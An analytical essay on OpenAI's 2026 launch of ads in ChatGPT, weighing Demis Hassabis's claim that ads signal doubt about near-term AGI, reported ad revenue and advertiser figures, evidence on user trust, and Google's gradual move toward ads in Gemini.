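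Hassabis would presumably put the figure much lower. If only 20% of the companies expecting AGI would sell ads, there are 10 of them among 55 ad sellers, and the estimate drops to about 18%. The general formula is Bayes' rule, where S means that the leaders expect AGI soon and A means that the company sells ads:

P(S | A) = P(A | S) P(S) / [P(A | S) P(S) + P(A | not S) P(not S)]

The result also depends on how confident someone was to begin with. Someone who was 80% confident that OpenAI's leaders expected AGI soon would drop to 76% under the first assumption and 47% under the second. But the main dispute is over P(A | S), the chance that a company expecting AGI soon would sell ads.

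Anthropic's case is some evidence for a low figure. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made bolder forecasts at Davos than almost anyone. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reported his prediction that AI would do the work of all software developers within a year and reach "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two. Two weeks later, his company ruled out ads in Claude. But it cited trust and incentives as its reasons, and it had far fewer free users to support. One company with a different business can't settle the figure for OpenAI.

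Given OpenAI's bills and hundreds of millions of free users, a roughly 70% chance that it would sell ads even if it believed AGI was near seems easier to defend than a 20% chance. Its need for cash and its uncertainty about when AGI will arrive would each be enough to make ads reasonable, and both applied in January. The announcement should also have surprised people less than it did, because OpenAI had hired a former head of the Facebook app months earlier. Anyone who had already taken that hire into account had less to learn from the ads.

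In the hedging example, selling ads makes sense for a company that thinks AGI is likely, but not for one that is almost certain of it. This supports a weaker version of Hassabis's claim: if OpenAI's leaders sounded certain in public, its ads are some evidence that they were less sure in private. Hassabis came close to saying this in May, in a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published. Without naming OpenAI, he said some of his peers were "way too certain" in their pronouncements and suggested that there might be "ulterior motives" behind some of the messaging, such as raising money.

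### What OpenAI's leaders said later in 2026

Nobody at OpenAI appears to have answered Hassabis's question directly. Friar came closest when she defended the ads at Davos that week, but she was explaining why OpenAI wanted a strong business model. Altman's long post in February was aimed at Anthropic and didn't address the point about AGI.

Altman's remarks in an August interview suggest an answer, though he was not talking about ads. He told the podcaster David Senra, in an interview transcribed by the Chinese news site ifeng, that he had been wrong about how fast AI would change business. When GPT-4 came out in 2023, he expected it to upend the software industry quickly, but people kept buying from the same companies and working in the same ways. He said the economy had a great deal of inertia, and that he was even a little glad of it because it would make the transition smoother. If customers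 take years to change their habits, a company with an extraordinary model can still need conventional sources of income. However, an admission made in August cannot show what Altman believed when OpenAI chose to sell ads.

OpenAI's claims about AGI became bolder in the same months. Early in the year, Altman told Forbes that the company had basically built AGI or come very close, then called this a "spiritual" statement, according to AivoraAI's *Sam Altman Interview Highlights 2026*. In April, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Big Technology that text models were "going to go to AGI". By July, Altman was describing AGI as very near. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, Brockman announced that humanity had entered the age of AGI, as Cheng (2026) recounted in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*.

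OpenAI was expanding its ads to more countries and formats at the time. Anyone who accepts Brockman's announcement has a counterexample to the third step of the argument, since a company that believed it had AGI was still selling ads. Those who prefer Hassabis's definition can reply that GPT-6 Astra was not AGI and that Brockman was using the word to sell a product. In January, Hassabis had complained about this use of the word.

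Altman also often uses the term "singularity", which is as loosely defined as AGI. It usually refers to a point at which AI advances too quickly for people to understand or control. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (ABC News, 2026) appeared in late July. In a podcast released on 6 December, Altman said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", according to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026). Because this forecast is so loose, it is hard to show that selling ads, or any other action, contradicts it.

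In the December interview, Altman also called for limits on how far and how fast AI may improve itself, because he was not confident that unlimited self-improvement would go well for people. Such limits would presumably delay some of the income from more powerful systems. A company that expects or hopes governments will impose them has another reason to keep other sources of revenue, even if it thinks AGI is near.

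### Hassabis's own estimate and Google

Google is also trying to build AGI, and it makes most of its money from advertising. Its existing ad business is little evidence of what it forecasts, because Google built most of it long before AGI seemed close, and no company would shut down a profitable business just because it expected a better one in a few years. Hassabis's question is about building something new, so the relevant decisions for Google are recent ones, such as selling ads in AI Mode.

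Hassabis's longer estimate in January made those decisions consistent with his argument. If AGI is five to ten years away, a new ad product that takes two years to build would have three to eight years to earn money before AGI arrives. Someone with that forecast can sell ads without contradiction, and can fairly ask why a rival who expects AGI in a year or two would do the same.

Hassabis may have thought AGI was closer than his estimate of "five to ten years" suggests. Kahn reported that Hassabis, appearing with Amodei at Davos, gave a 50% chance of AGI "within the decade". That could mean by the end of 2030, which would give AGI about an even chance of arriving within five years, or it could mean within ten years, which would be more cautious than his other estimate.

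His timeline then shortened quickly. In May he told Axios that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now thought 2029 was possible. In October he told the Wall Street Journal that it was two to three years away. "It's soon," he said. "I'm updating nearer and nearer." Kanchwala calculated in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that this meant roughly 2028 or 2029, and noted that news outlets disagree about some of Hassabis's earlier figures.

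Hassabis still held AGI to a demanding standard. He had proposed what he calls the Einstein Test, in which researchers would train a system only on knowledge from before 1912 and see whether it could work out general relativity by itself, as Einstein had by 1915. He now expected AGI by that standard about as soon as some of his rivals, in January, had expected AGI by easier ones.

On this forecast, a new ad product that took two years to build would launch at most a year before AGI arrived. Google DeepMind was still recruiting a director to build ads for Gemini by early December, so Hassabis's question from January now applies to his own company.

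Google has good answers to the charge that selling ads contradicts a belief that AGI is near. It already has the advertisers and the technology, so adding ads to Gemini would take less work than OpenAI needed to add them to ChatGPT. Hassabis stopped running the lab in August, and the executives who decide on ads may expect AGI later than he does, or may want a hedge in case he is wrong. But OpenAI can give the last two answers as well, since the people who sell its ads are not the ones who forecast AGI, and none of them can be sure when it will arrive. If those answers are acceptable from Google, the ads in ChatGPT are weak evidence that Altman doubts AGI is near.

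## How users and advertisers responded to ChatGPT ads

Hassabis told Fried in January that Google would watch how users responded to ChatGPT's ads and was in no hurry to copy them. Over the next ten months, more advertisers joined, ad prices fell, and ad revenue rose to a reported $3 billion a year. ChatGPT also kept gaining users. There is much less evidence about whether people would trust an assistant with ads, which was Hassabis's concern.

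### Complaints before the first ad

In early December 2025, weeks before OpenAI announced any advertising in ChatGPT, users complained about suggestions that looked like ads. ChatGPT was suggesting outside companies' apps, such as the exercise company Peloton's, in unrelated conversations, including to some paying subscribers. OpenAI's staff replied that these were not ads because no company had paid for them, but OpenAI admitted that it had handled the suggestions badly and switched them off.

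The episode was small, but it suggests that users judge a suggestion by how it looks and whether it fits the conversation, since they can't see whether anybody paid for it. An assistant can lose some trust if it makes an unpaid suggestion that seems out of place. By the same reasoning, it might lose very little if a paid suggestion is relevant and clearly labeled. OpenAI was counting on roughly this when it announced its ads the following month.

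### From one country to 89

OpenAI began showing ads to American users on 9 February 2026, but at first they were so rare that outsiders had trouble finding any. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads hit $100m in six weeks* (2026), the first independent sightings came around 20 February, when the search intelligence firm Adthena checked more than 500 prompts and found ads in about 0.8% of the responses, or about four ads. In late March, an OpenAI spokesperson said that about 85% of users were eligible to see ads but fewer than 20% saw one on any given day.

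OpenAI then expanded ads quickly. On 26 March it said it would start pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand within weeks, and on 7 May it added the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea to its plans. Rijo reported that ads were available in more than 40 countries by the end of August and in 63 by 24 September. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* announced an expansion on 21 October that brought the total to 89. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gave the total as 83, but 63 plus 26 is 89.

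The number of advertisers grew even faster, from more than 600 in March to about 20,000 in late August. By October, over 100,000 had run campaigns. The October figure is cumulative, so it presumably includes some advertisers that had stopped.

### How much the ads earn

All the public figures for ad revenue are run rates from OpenAI. A spokesperson gave Reuters the first one for its article *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* (2026). Friar gave the two most recent at an industry event in early December, according to EconoTimes.

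| Date in 2026 | Annualized ad revenue | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | $100 million | Reuters |
| 31 August | $1 billion | OpenAI |
| Before the holiday season | $2 billion | EconoTimes |
| After Cyber Monday, 30 November | $3 billion | EconoTimes |

The last increase is probably in part seasonal. Shops spend heavily on advertising around Cyber Monday and compete for the same space, which raises both the number of ads and their price.

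How much the holiday inflates the run rate depends on the period used to calculate it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, noted that companies may base a run rate on a quarter, a month or even a single day, and that OpenAI declined to say how it calculates its own. Muppidi (2026), in *Sources*, had earlier reported that OpenAI multiplies the last four weeks' revenue by 12. It is unclear whether Friar used that method for ads.

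Under the four-week method, a run rate of $2 billion means ads earned about $167 million in four weeks, or $6 million a day, while $3 billion means $250 million in four weeks. If the four days from Black Friday to Cyber Monday explained the whole difference, ads would have needed to earn about $27 million on each of them, four and a half times the usual amount. Under the one-day method, ads would have needed to earn only $8.2 million on Cyber Monday, compared with $5.5 million on an ordinary day. That 50% increase is easy to believe, whereas four days at more than four times the normal level are hard to believe. Either the business was also growing fast in November for other reasons, or Friar's figure is based on a very short period. The January and February figures should help to settle this, because retailers usually cut back on advertising after the holidays.

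The $3 billion pace does not show that OpenAI has beaten its reported target for 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had told investors to expect $2.5 billion of ad revenue this year. That target counts money earned between January and December, and for most of the year the ads were earning far less than they do now.

The four run rates allow a rough estimate of ad revenue for 2026. Suppose the run rate rose in a straight line from zero on 9 February to $100 million on 26 March, then to $1 billion on 31 August and $2 billion in mid-November. If it has been $3 billion since then and stays there through the end of the year, ads would bring in about $930 million in 2026, a little over a third of the target. This is probably too high, because it applies the Cyber Monday pace to six weeks.

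EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in August. Its principal analyst called the target "all but impossible" to meet, but also thought OpenAI had built the business with "amazing speed". Both statements are fair. Internal documents leaked earlier in the year had projected $1 billion for 2026, according to PPC Land, and ad revenue may come close to that. OpenAI appears to have fallen behind mainly because it gave investors a much higher figure in the spring.

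### Small sums per user

A run rate of $1 billion across a billion weekly users is about $1 per user per year. By December it was closer to $2.50 per user, based on the holiday pace and the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI reported in October. Many users see no ads because they subscribe to a more expensive plan or live in a country without them, so the average for those who do is somewhat higher.

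At the CPM of $25 reported in June, earning $1 billion a year takes 40 billion ad views, or less than one a week for each weekly user. In March, when the CPM was about $60, a run rate of $100 million took only about 1.7 billion views a year. If the June price still held in August, the number of ads shown had grown about 24-fold while revenue grew tenfold. These view counts are only conversions from revenue, because by August most campaigns paid for clicks or sales instead of views, but they show that OpenAI's growth came from showing many more ads at lower prices.

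Google earned $294.7 billion from advertising in 2025, according to Alphabet's annual results. At their December pace, ChatGPT's ads would earn about 1% of that in a year. However, Google has been selling ads for 25 years, and few ad businesses have probably reached 1% of its size in ten months.

OpenAI plans an advertising business on Google's scale. Axios reported that the company projects ad revenue of $11 billion in 2027, $25 billion in 2028, $53 billion in 2029 and $100 billion in 2030, when it expects its products to have 2.75 billion weekly users. The 2030 revenue would be about $36 per user, nearly fifteen times the annual December figure. At a CPM of $25, each user would have to see an average of about four ads a day, counting days when they don't open ChatGPT. OpenAI could show fewer ads if advertisers paid much more for each one.

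Some forecasters expect a much smaller market than OpenAI does. EMARKETER expects American companies to spend $5.41 billion on ads in all AI chatbots in 2030. OpenAI's projection is nearly twenty times larger. It covers the whole world, so the two are not directly comparable, but that difference can hardly explain the gap. EMARKETER's forecast may be too low, because ChatGPT alone was running at more than half that amount worldwide by December 2026.

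### What advertisers paid and what they got

The first advertisers in ChatGPT included Target, Ford and Adobe, and each had to commit at least $200,000, according to PPC Land. OpenAI charged about $60 per thousand impressions, which was similar to the rate for a spot during a National Football League broadcast and more than three times what Meta charged. Early testers of OpenAI's Ads Manager received weekly spreadsheets of views and clicks. OpenAI had no tracking code for advertisers' websites yet, so advertisers couldn't reliably tell whether people who saw an ad later bought anything.

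Stan (2026), in *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses*, reported in June that the price had dropped from $60 to $25 per thousand impressions in ten weeks. "Collapse" may be too strong a word, because the first price was what a few large companies would pay to be early, and some of them were probably paying for the publicity and experience as much as for the ads. A business that wants tens of thousands of smaller advertisers has to charge what an ad is worth to them. Still, the fall shows that the opening price was no guide to what ChatGPT ads would earn at scale, and revenue estimates based on it would have been far too high.

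OpenAI also introduced payment per click for some ads in April, which EMARKETER described as an answer to complaints about limited performance data. Charging by the click instead of by the view shifts the risk that nobody clicks from the advertiser to OpenAI. At $60 per thousand views, an advertiser pays $6 a click if 1% of viewers click, and $60 a click if 0.1% do. At the $3 to $5 a click that OpenAI recommends as a starting bid, it earns $25 per thousand views if between five and eight people in a thousand click. OpenAI later offered small businesses ads that they pay for only if the ad produces a verifiable result.

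The Ads Manager and the Pixel, OpenAI's tracking code, addressed many early complaints about buying and measurement, but complaints about results continued. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) noted that several agencies wrote on LinkedIn in late August that they were not seeing performance from ChatGPT ads. OpenAI announced its billion-dollar run rate a few days later. The agencies' posts are anecdotal, and agencies happy with their results had less reason to post.

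According to PPC Land, OpenAI barred companies in the pilot from publicly discussing prices, performance data or internal results, and required them to get its approval for any external material. The shortage of detailed complaints in February and March is therefore weak evidence of how well the ads worked. Even so, EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads hit $100 million in annualized revenues, but doubts remain* reported lingering problems with the format at the time.

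Two early results measured how often chatbot users bought products, but neither measured the performance of ads. Criteo, an advertising technology company, found in a sample of 500 retailers that visitors arriving from chatbots such as ChatGPT were about 1.5 times as likely to buy as visitors from other referring sites. Walmart found that shoppers offered a purchase inside ChatGPT bought about a third as often as those who had to click through to Walmart's own website. PPC Land saw a contradiction between the two, but Criteo compared chatbots with other sources of visitors, while Walmart compared two checkouts for people already using ChatGPT. Both results could easily be true if ChatGPT is good at referring shoppers to retailers but bad at handling purchases itself. Criteo became OpenAI's first advertising technology partner in March, so it had an interest in the result.

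Spending is perhaps a better guide to what advertisers thought. In March, 600 advertisers were spending $100 million a year, or about $167,000 each, which was close to the required minimum. By late August, the figures were $1 billion and 20,000 advertisers, or $50,000 each. Before the holidays, spending was on pace for $2 billion, which would average $20,000 across the 100,000 companies that had run campaigns, though those still buying must have averaged more. Most of this decline probably reflects small businesses joining.

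A total can keep rising while many advertisers are disappointed, as long as new ones arrive faster than old ones leave. To tell whether the ads work, an outsider would need to know what share of the advertisers who started in, say, June were still buying in December, and whether they had raised their budgets. Dugan wrote in September that OpenAI's early partners were "now scaling in substantial ways", but he gave no names or amounts.

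### What OpenAI measured

In a 26 March update to its launch post, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics", low dismissal rates and steady improvement in the ads' relevance. It cited these results as grounds for expanding to other countries.

There is no particular reason to doubt this, but it is weak evidence. OpenAI did not say what the metrics were, how large a change they could detect or which users it had compared. The ads had been running for only six weeks, and most users saw none on a typical day, so an average across all users could easily hide an effect. If ads lowered trust by five points among people who had seen one, and only a fifth of users had, the overall average would fall by one point.

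Dismissal rates are even harder to interpret, because they count only people who noticed an ad and cared enough to hide it. Most people scroll past ads they dislike, on ChatGPT as elsewhere, so a low rate is consistent with either contentment or indifference. It also doesn't measure whether people believe the answer above the ad.

The ads have also become much more common since then. Southern reported that they were appearing in nearly half of American desktop users' chats about video games by September. OpenAI's projections for 2030 would require many more ads per user, or much higher prices. A finding that users tolerated a rare ad in March 2026 is weak evidence of how they would react to several a day.

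Most respondents to Forrester's survey said they would keep using free ChatGPT with ads, and this proved roughly right, since there was no mass departure. The survey does not show whether those who stayed trust the answers as much as before.

### More users, for ChatGPT and Gemini

ChatGPT grew from about 800 million weekly users in January to more than a billion in August and 1.2 billion in October, so ads did not stop its growth. This counts against the strongest version of Hassabis's worry, that people will abandon an assistant once its owner starts taking advertisers' money, at least at the number of ads OpenAI has shown so far.

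Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that the ad-free Gemini app also grew, from 650 million monthly users in the third quarter of 2025 to more than a billion a year later. He also cites the measurement firm Comscore, which found that ChatGPT's share of American prompts across seven AI assistants fell from 70% in January to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. ChatGPT introduced ads in February, but these figures don't establish that the ads caused the shift.

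Gemini's quarterly figures give little support to the idea that ads drove large numbers of people from ChatGPT to Gemini. The app gained about 100 million monthly users in the last quarter of 2025, before ChatGPT had ads. It gained about 200 million over the next two quarters combined, the same pace, and then only about 50 million in the third quarter of 2026, as ads were spreading to dozens of countries. A large shift from ChatGPT should have sped up Gemini's growth. However, the figures are rounded, and they would not show whether people who already used both apps began to use Gemini more.

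Comscore's shares could reflect that kind of shift, but Comscore did not publish the size of its panel or a margin of error. ChatGPT's share could also fall while its use rose. If Americans sent twice as many prompts in June as in January, its share could drop from 70% to 50% while its own prompts rose by more than 40%. Gemini was already catching up in December, which is why Altman declared the code red and paused work on ads. People may have moved to Gemini because it had improved, or because it came with a phone or browser they already used.

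Subscription cancellations also would not settle whether users disliked the ads, because most of the people who see them are free users with nothing to cancel. Plus and Pro subscribers see no ads, so a rise in paying customers after February might mean that annoyed users upgraded to avoid them.

### A comparison that would measure trust

User numbers can't show that trust in ChatGPT held up, because they don't show what would have happened without ads. Without ads, ChatGPT might have had 1.3 billion weekly users by October, or it might have had the same number of users who told it more. Someone who still asks for recipes every day but has stopped mentioning their debts is still counted as a weekly user. Hassabis's universal assistant is supposed to know its user well, so users sharing less would matter more for it than having fewer users.

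OpenAI could measure this by showing no ads to a random group of free users for a year and comparing them with everyone else on the free tier. Because the groups would be random, a lasting difference between them would be an effect of the ads. With a billion users, even 1% would be enough to detect very small differences. Users who have switched ads off themselves would not work as a comparison group, because they probably already distrusted ads and they also get fewer messages.

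OpenAI's choice of measures would matter as much as the test's design. Return visits are the easiest to count, but it would be more informative to measure whether users still raise personal subjects, leave ChatGPT's memory on, and act on its product recommendations without checking them elsewhere. OpenAI may already run such a test, and its "trust metrics" may come from one, but it has not published the details.

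Outsiders could get a cruder answer from the order in which countries received ads. American users had them from 9 February, while Canadians had none until some time after 26 March. If U is a measure of use or trust in the United States, C is the same measure in Canada, and 1 and 2 stand for before and after the American launch, an estimate of the effect is

(U₂ − U₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

If messages per free user rose by 4% in the United States and 7% in Canada over those weeks, the ads would be a plausible reason for the three-point difference. This assumes that use would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both countries.

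That condition is doubtful here. Anthropic's commercials attacking ads in AI ran during the Super Bowl on 8 February, the day before the launch, so Americans saw the ads and a well-funded campaign against them at almost the same time. The ads were also rarest in the first weeks after the launch. Later launches avoid both problems but have others. For example, Google restricted free Gemini accounts to its lightest model from 9 October, according to Rijo, which may have sent some people back to ChatGPT whatever they thought of its ads. Each country where OpenAI introduces ads also leaves one fewer ad-free country for comparison.

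## How Google went from "no plans" to developing ads for Gemini

Six weeks before Hassabis spoke at Davos, Google denied a report that it was planning ads for Gemini. Adweek, an advertising trade publication, reported on 8 December 2025 that Google had told clients to expect the ads in 2026. Its sources were ad agency buyers who asked for anonymity because their meetings with Google were private. According to Search Engine Journal, the buyers said Google had shown them no prototypes or technical specifications, and they knew little about formats, prices or testing. But they said the ads would be separate from the ones in AI Mode.

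Dan Taylor, Google's vice president of global ads, replied on X the same evening. He blamed "uninformed, anonymous sources who are making inaccurate claims" and wrote that the Gemini app had no ads and that there were "no current plans to change that". Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2025) reported that Google's ads liaison, Ginny Marvin, passed his denial on to advertisers. According to PPC Land's *Google denies Gemini ads despite advertiser briefings on 2026 rollout*, marketers and analysts immediately noticed the word "current" because it left Google free to make plans later.

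The two accounts conflict less than Taylor's tone suggested. "Plans" can mean anything from a launch date to a team exploring an idea, and a salesperson can tell a client to expect ads next year before anyone has approved them. A year later, Adweek's sources appear to have been right that Google was moving toward ads in Gemini but wrong about the timing, since Gemini still had none in early December 2026. Outsiders can't tell whether Taylor was also right about Google's internal plans.

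When Hassabis said in January that Google had "no plans" for ads in Gemini, he was repeating what Google's ad business had already said publicly. He ran the lab that built Gemini, not the business that would sell ads in it, so his statement adds little independent evidence about Google's intentions.

### A gradual change of tone

Google's executives soon became more open to ads in Gemini. During Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, held in early February, an analyst asked about making money from the Gemini app. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, said Google was focused on the free tier and subscriptions, but that ads had "always been part of scaling products to reach billions of people". He said they could be valuable "if done well", the same condition Hassabis had attached to ads at Davos. He added that Google would share any plans "at the right moment" and was "not rushing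 anything here".

Around March, Nick Fox, a senior vice president at Google, was asked about ads in Gemini and told WIRED that the company was "not ruling them out". He expected lessons from AI Mode to "likely carry over" to Gemini. Search Engine Land's *Google leaves door open to ads in Gemini* called this a reversal, which slightly overstates the change, since neither Taylor nor Hassabis had ruled ads out either. But Fox also treated the matter as a "prioritization question", which implies that Google had no objection in principle and was only deciding what to work on first. Hassabis's answers in January had mostly been about whether people could trust an assistant that carried ads.

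Schindler went further on 29 April, when the analyst Michael Nathanson asked what was guiding Google's decision about ads in Gemini. In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), he mostly repeated his February answer, including the line about not rushing. He said Google was concentrating on AI Mode for now, but added that it believed "the format that works well in AI Mode would transfer successfully" to the Gemini app.

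This is hard to reconcile with Hassabis's claim in January that search and assistants were completely different uses. If they were, Google would have little reason to expect the same format to work in both. Schindler could correctly reply that AI Mode is conversational, and closer to an assistant than to a page of links. But then the ads Google was already showing in AI Mode raise much the same concern about trust that Hassabis raised about ChatGPT.

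Google was also turning Gemini into a place to shop. In January it introduced the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard developed with Shopify, Etsy, Walmart and others that lets AI systems complete purchases from different merchants. Schindler told investors in April that the protocol would power a new checkout in AI Mode and the Gemini app. Asked how shopping agents would affect the ad business, he said Google was designing them so that users would still see things like customer service and brand loyalty, not just price. Once an agent includes those, he said, "you obviously have the ability for interesting advertising models".

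### Ads in AI Mode

Google began testing ads in AI Mode in May 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced its own. By early 2026 it was testing ads below the AI's response, the position OpenAI also chose. In January it started a pilot called Direct Offers, in which retailers supply discounts and Google's AI selects which to show to people who seem ready to buy. Shopping ads followed in February. In May, Google named Chewy, Gap and L'Oréal among the brands in the pilot and said retailers would soon be able to combine discounts, giveaways and local coupons.

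Google also introduced Business Agent for Leads, an ad with a chatbot inside it. In Google's example, a student researching universities clicks "Chat" and gets answers based on a university's website instead of filling in a form. Four months later, OpenAI announced a test of a similar product, Sponsored Agents.

Some of Google's newer ad formats are much closer to the AI's answer than an ordinary ChatGPT ad. Google's *Ads in AI Mode*, a page for advertisers, describes labeled ads "integrated directly into AI-generated responses" that "explain exactly why your product is the best answer to a question". Google's slogan for them is "your brand doesn't just show up - it answers".

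Suppose a user asks for a quiet dishwasher that will fit a narrow kitchen. ChatGPT might show a dishwasher ad below its answer. In the format Google describes, a sponsored section within the answer could present the advertiser's machine as the best choice because it is quiet and only 45 centimeters wide. Both facts may be correct, but the user reads a reasoned case for the company that paid, in a similar style to the rest of the answer, and may get only a brief mention of its competitors. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment on sponsored books, chatbots instructed to persuade shifted people's choices in much this way, and labels made little difference.

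Google keeps ads separate from unpaid results and shows none when it has nothing relevant, according to Search Engine Land. In February, PPC Land's *Google unveils shopping ads in AI Mode doubling down on conversational commerce* recounted Taylor's explanation that people have longer exchanges in AI Mode than in ordinary search, so an ad that comes too early can feel "intrusive" and create "a trust problem". Taylor, who is in charge of Google's ads, therefore shared some of Hassabis's worry, which makes it less likely that Hassabis made up the worry to embarrass a rival.

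On 28 October 2026, *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that Google was extending these ads to ten more countries, including India, Canada, Australia and Nigeria. Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom would follow before the end of the year. In the United States, Google also began allowing ads in answers to follow-up questions. Google can therefore wait until a user's purpose is clear before showing an ad, which might reduce the problem Taylor described, but it also has more places to put ads.

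Google told advertisers that people in AI Mode already click on sponsored and unpaid product listings at similar rates. Schwartz was unsure how much this meant, because product listings are highly visual, and he wondered how text links would compare. The similar rates may mean that the sponsored products are as useful as the others, or that people don't notice which ones are sponsored.

AI had meanwhile made more of Google's searches suitable for ads. An analyst on the April call said about 20% of searches had historically carried ads. Schindler saw "upside in that coverage number" because Gemini models could work out what people wanted from long, complex searches that Google had previously struggled to match with ads. Google would need a similar ability to place ads in Gemini conversations, where people often write at length and mention several things.

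### The October privacy change

Google updated its privacy policy in October 2026 to say it could use information shared through Personal Intelligence to personalize ads. Personal Intelligence lets Google's AI products draw on a user's other Google services, such as Gmail and Photos. Slashdot's *Google Says Gmail and Photos Data Shared with AI Search* (2026) explained that Google does not use the contents of Gmail, Drive or Photos to target ads by default, but may do so if a user connects them to eligible services. *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reported that the affected ads include those in AI Mode.

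Suppose someone who has connected Gmail to AI Mode has a hotel confirmation for Lisbon in their inbox and asks about comfortable shoes. Google could show them an ad for shoes suited to steep cobbled streets, though they never mentioned the trip. Many people would find that helpful, but someone who connected Gmail only so that AI Mode could look up a booking might be surprised that the connection also affected the ads.

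Google had been undecided about this only months earlier. Asked around March whether such personal data could influence search ads, Fox said it was "TBD", according to The Keyword's *Google Outlines AI Ads Strategy as Gemini Hits 750M Users*. He added that private information would stay private, but ads could be "contextually consistent" with it. OpenAI similarly uses personal data to choose ads without passing it to advertisers.

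The change did not open conversations in the Gemini app to advertising. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) comes with a section of privacy questions, last updated on 26 October. There, Google tells users that their chats "are not being used to show you ads" and promises to "communicate it clearly" if this changes.

That commitment may be narrower than it sounds, because it covers only showing ads. The notice also permits Google to use chats to develop new services and improve its machine-learning technologies, subject to users' settings. Google could perhaps train a model on Gemini chats to recognize when someone wants to buy something, and still truthfully say it was not using those chats to show ads. There is no evidence that Google has done this, but it would need some source of realistic conversations to build an ad system for Gemini.

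### The DeepMind job listing

On 1 December 2026, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a nonprofit newsroom in London, revealed that Google DeepMind was recruiting an engineering director to build ads into the Gemini app. *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) summarized the Bureau's findings and linked to a copy of the listing archived the day before. The job was in California, according to *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats* (Dergarabedian, 2026).

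Google wants the director to develop models that recognize commercial intent from clues across several messages and match users with relevant advertisers' offers. It also requires paid content to be safe and clearly distinguishable from other content.

After the Bureau contacted Google, the company changed the job title from "GeminiApp Ads" to "GeminiApp Monetization" but left the description, which still mentioned the advertising work, unchanged. A spokesperson declined to comment and referred the Bureau to Google's remarks in April. Schindler had said then that Google was not rushing. That could still be true, since the company has only started to recruit, but the new title suggests that Google would have preferred less attention.

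The Bureau's headline, "Google to roll out ads on Gemini and use chat data for targeting", goes further than the listing. *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (Dosi, 2026) also presented the ads as on their way. Companies do cancel projects they have hired people for, and Horne was right to say that this was not "ironclad confirmation". Still, a company does not usually hire a director for a product it does not intend to build. "No plans" adequately described Google's public position in January, but no longer did in December.

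Google has not said when or where in the Gemini app ads might appear, or whether paying subscribers would see them. It is also unclear whether the ad system would use only the current conversation or also past chats and connected services. A new director would probably need months to build a team and a product, so ads would be unlikely before 2027. Moving a format over from AI Mode, as Schindler suggested Google could do, might take less time.

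### Guessing what a user wants to buy

The listing describes an engineering solution to the difficulty Hassabis raised with Fried. He had said ads suit search because Google knows what the user wants. If Google can infer this from a conversation, it can treat part of that conversation like a search. OpenAI's ad system already works in much the same way, using a language model to interpret several turns of a chat before choosing ads.

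However, inferring what a user wants is different from being told. A user might mention that their lease ends in March and that they are expecting a baby, then ask about schools in a nearby town. They may well be about to look for a bigger home, but they have not asked for help finding one, and an ad from an estate agent would show them that Google had inferred this from their messages.

Such a system would also make many mistakes, because most conversations have nothing to do with buying. In the American panel that Southern reported on, about 7% of ChatGPT conversations showed an intent to purchase. Suppose the same is true of Gemini, and that a model recognizes 90% of those conversations but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 conversations, it would flag

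0.90 × 70 + 0.05 × 930 = 63 + 46.5 ≈ 110

About 47 of the 110, or 42%, would be conversations in which the user did not want to buy anything. The error rates are invented, but the same difficulty arises whenever a model is used to detect something rare. Google could set a stricter threshold to show fewer ads to people who don't want to buy anything, but it would then miss more of the people who do and earn less. In choosing a threshold, Google would partly be deciding how much irritation to accept for a given amount of revenue.

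Requiring paid content to be distinguishable does not ensure that recommendations are "unbiased and untainted", which was Hassabis's other concern. Labels only identify which part of the screen an advertiser paid for. Google may well promise that ads will not influence Gemini's answers, as OpenAI has for ChatGPT, but it has no reason to do so before announcing any ads.

### Whether Google's caution was self-interested

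Hassabis may have described Google's position accurately, and the company may then have done what he had said it would. On this reading, Google watched how people reacted to ads in ChatGPT, saw that most of them kept using it, and began developing its own ads. The dates are consistent with this, Google's public statements changed gradually, and there is no proof that it had approved ads for Gemini by January. The main evidence against this reading is Adweek's report, whose sources had not seen a product.

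This reading probably gives too much weight to OpenAI's experience. Fox and Schindler said Google was learning about ads in AI from AI Mode, where it had been running its own tests since 2025. Google could learn from those tests which formats people click on and what advertisers will pay. The tests were less useful for finding out whether people would abandon a personal assistant over ads, but Google could watch ChatGPT for that at no risk to itself.

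The less flattering reading is that Google was criticizing a rival for doing something that Google had the money to postpone. In January, Storyboard18 pointed out that the criticism sounded odd from a company that depends on advertising. A couple of months later, Search Engine Land wrote that Google's revenue gave it "the luxury of patience" while OpenAI was under pressure to increase its own.

At its December pace, ChatGPT's ad business earns about $2.50 a year for each weekly user. If Google had earned that much from each of Gemini's billion monthly users, it would have made $2.5 billion a year, or 0.6% of Alphabet's 2025 revenue of $403 billion. Ads make up about 6% of OpenAI's revenue at the current rate, so going without them would cost OpenAI roughly ten times as large a share of its revenue. Google's search business takes less than five days to bring in $3 billion, the annualized revenue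 of ChatGPT's ads.

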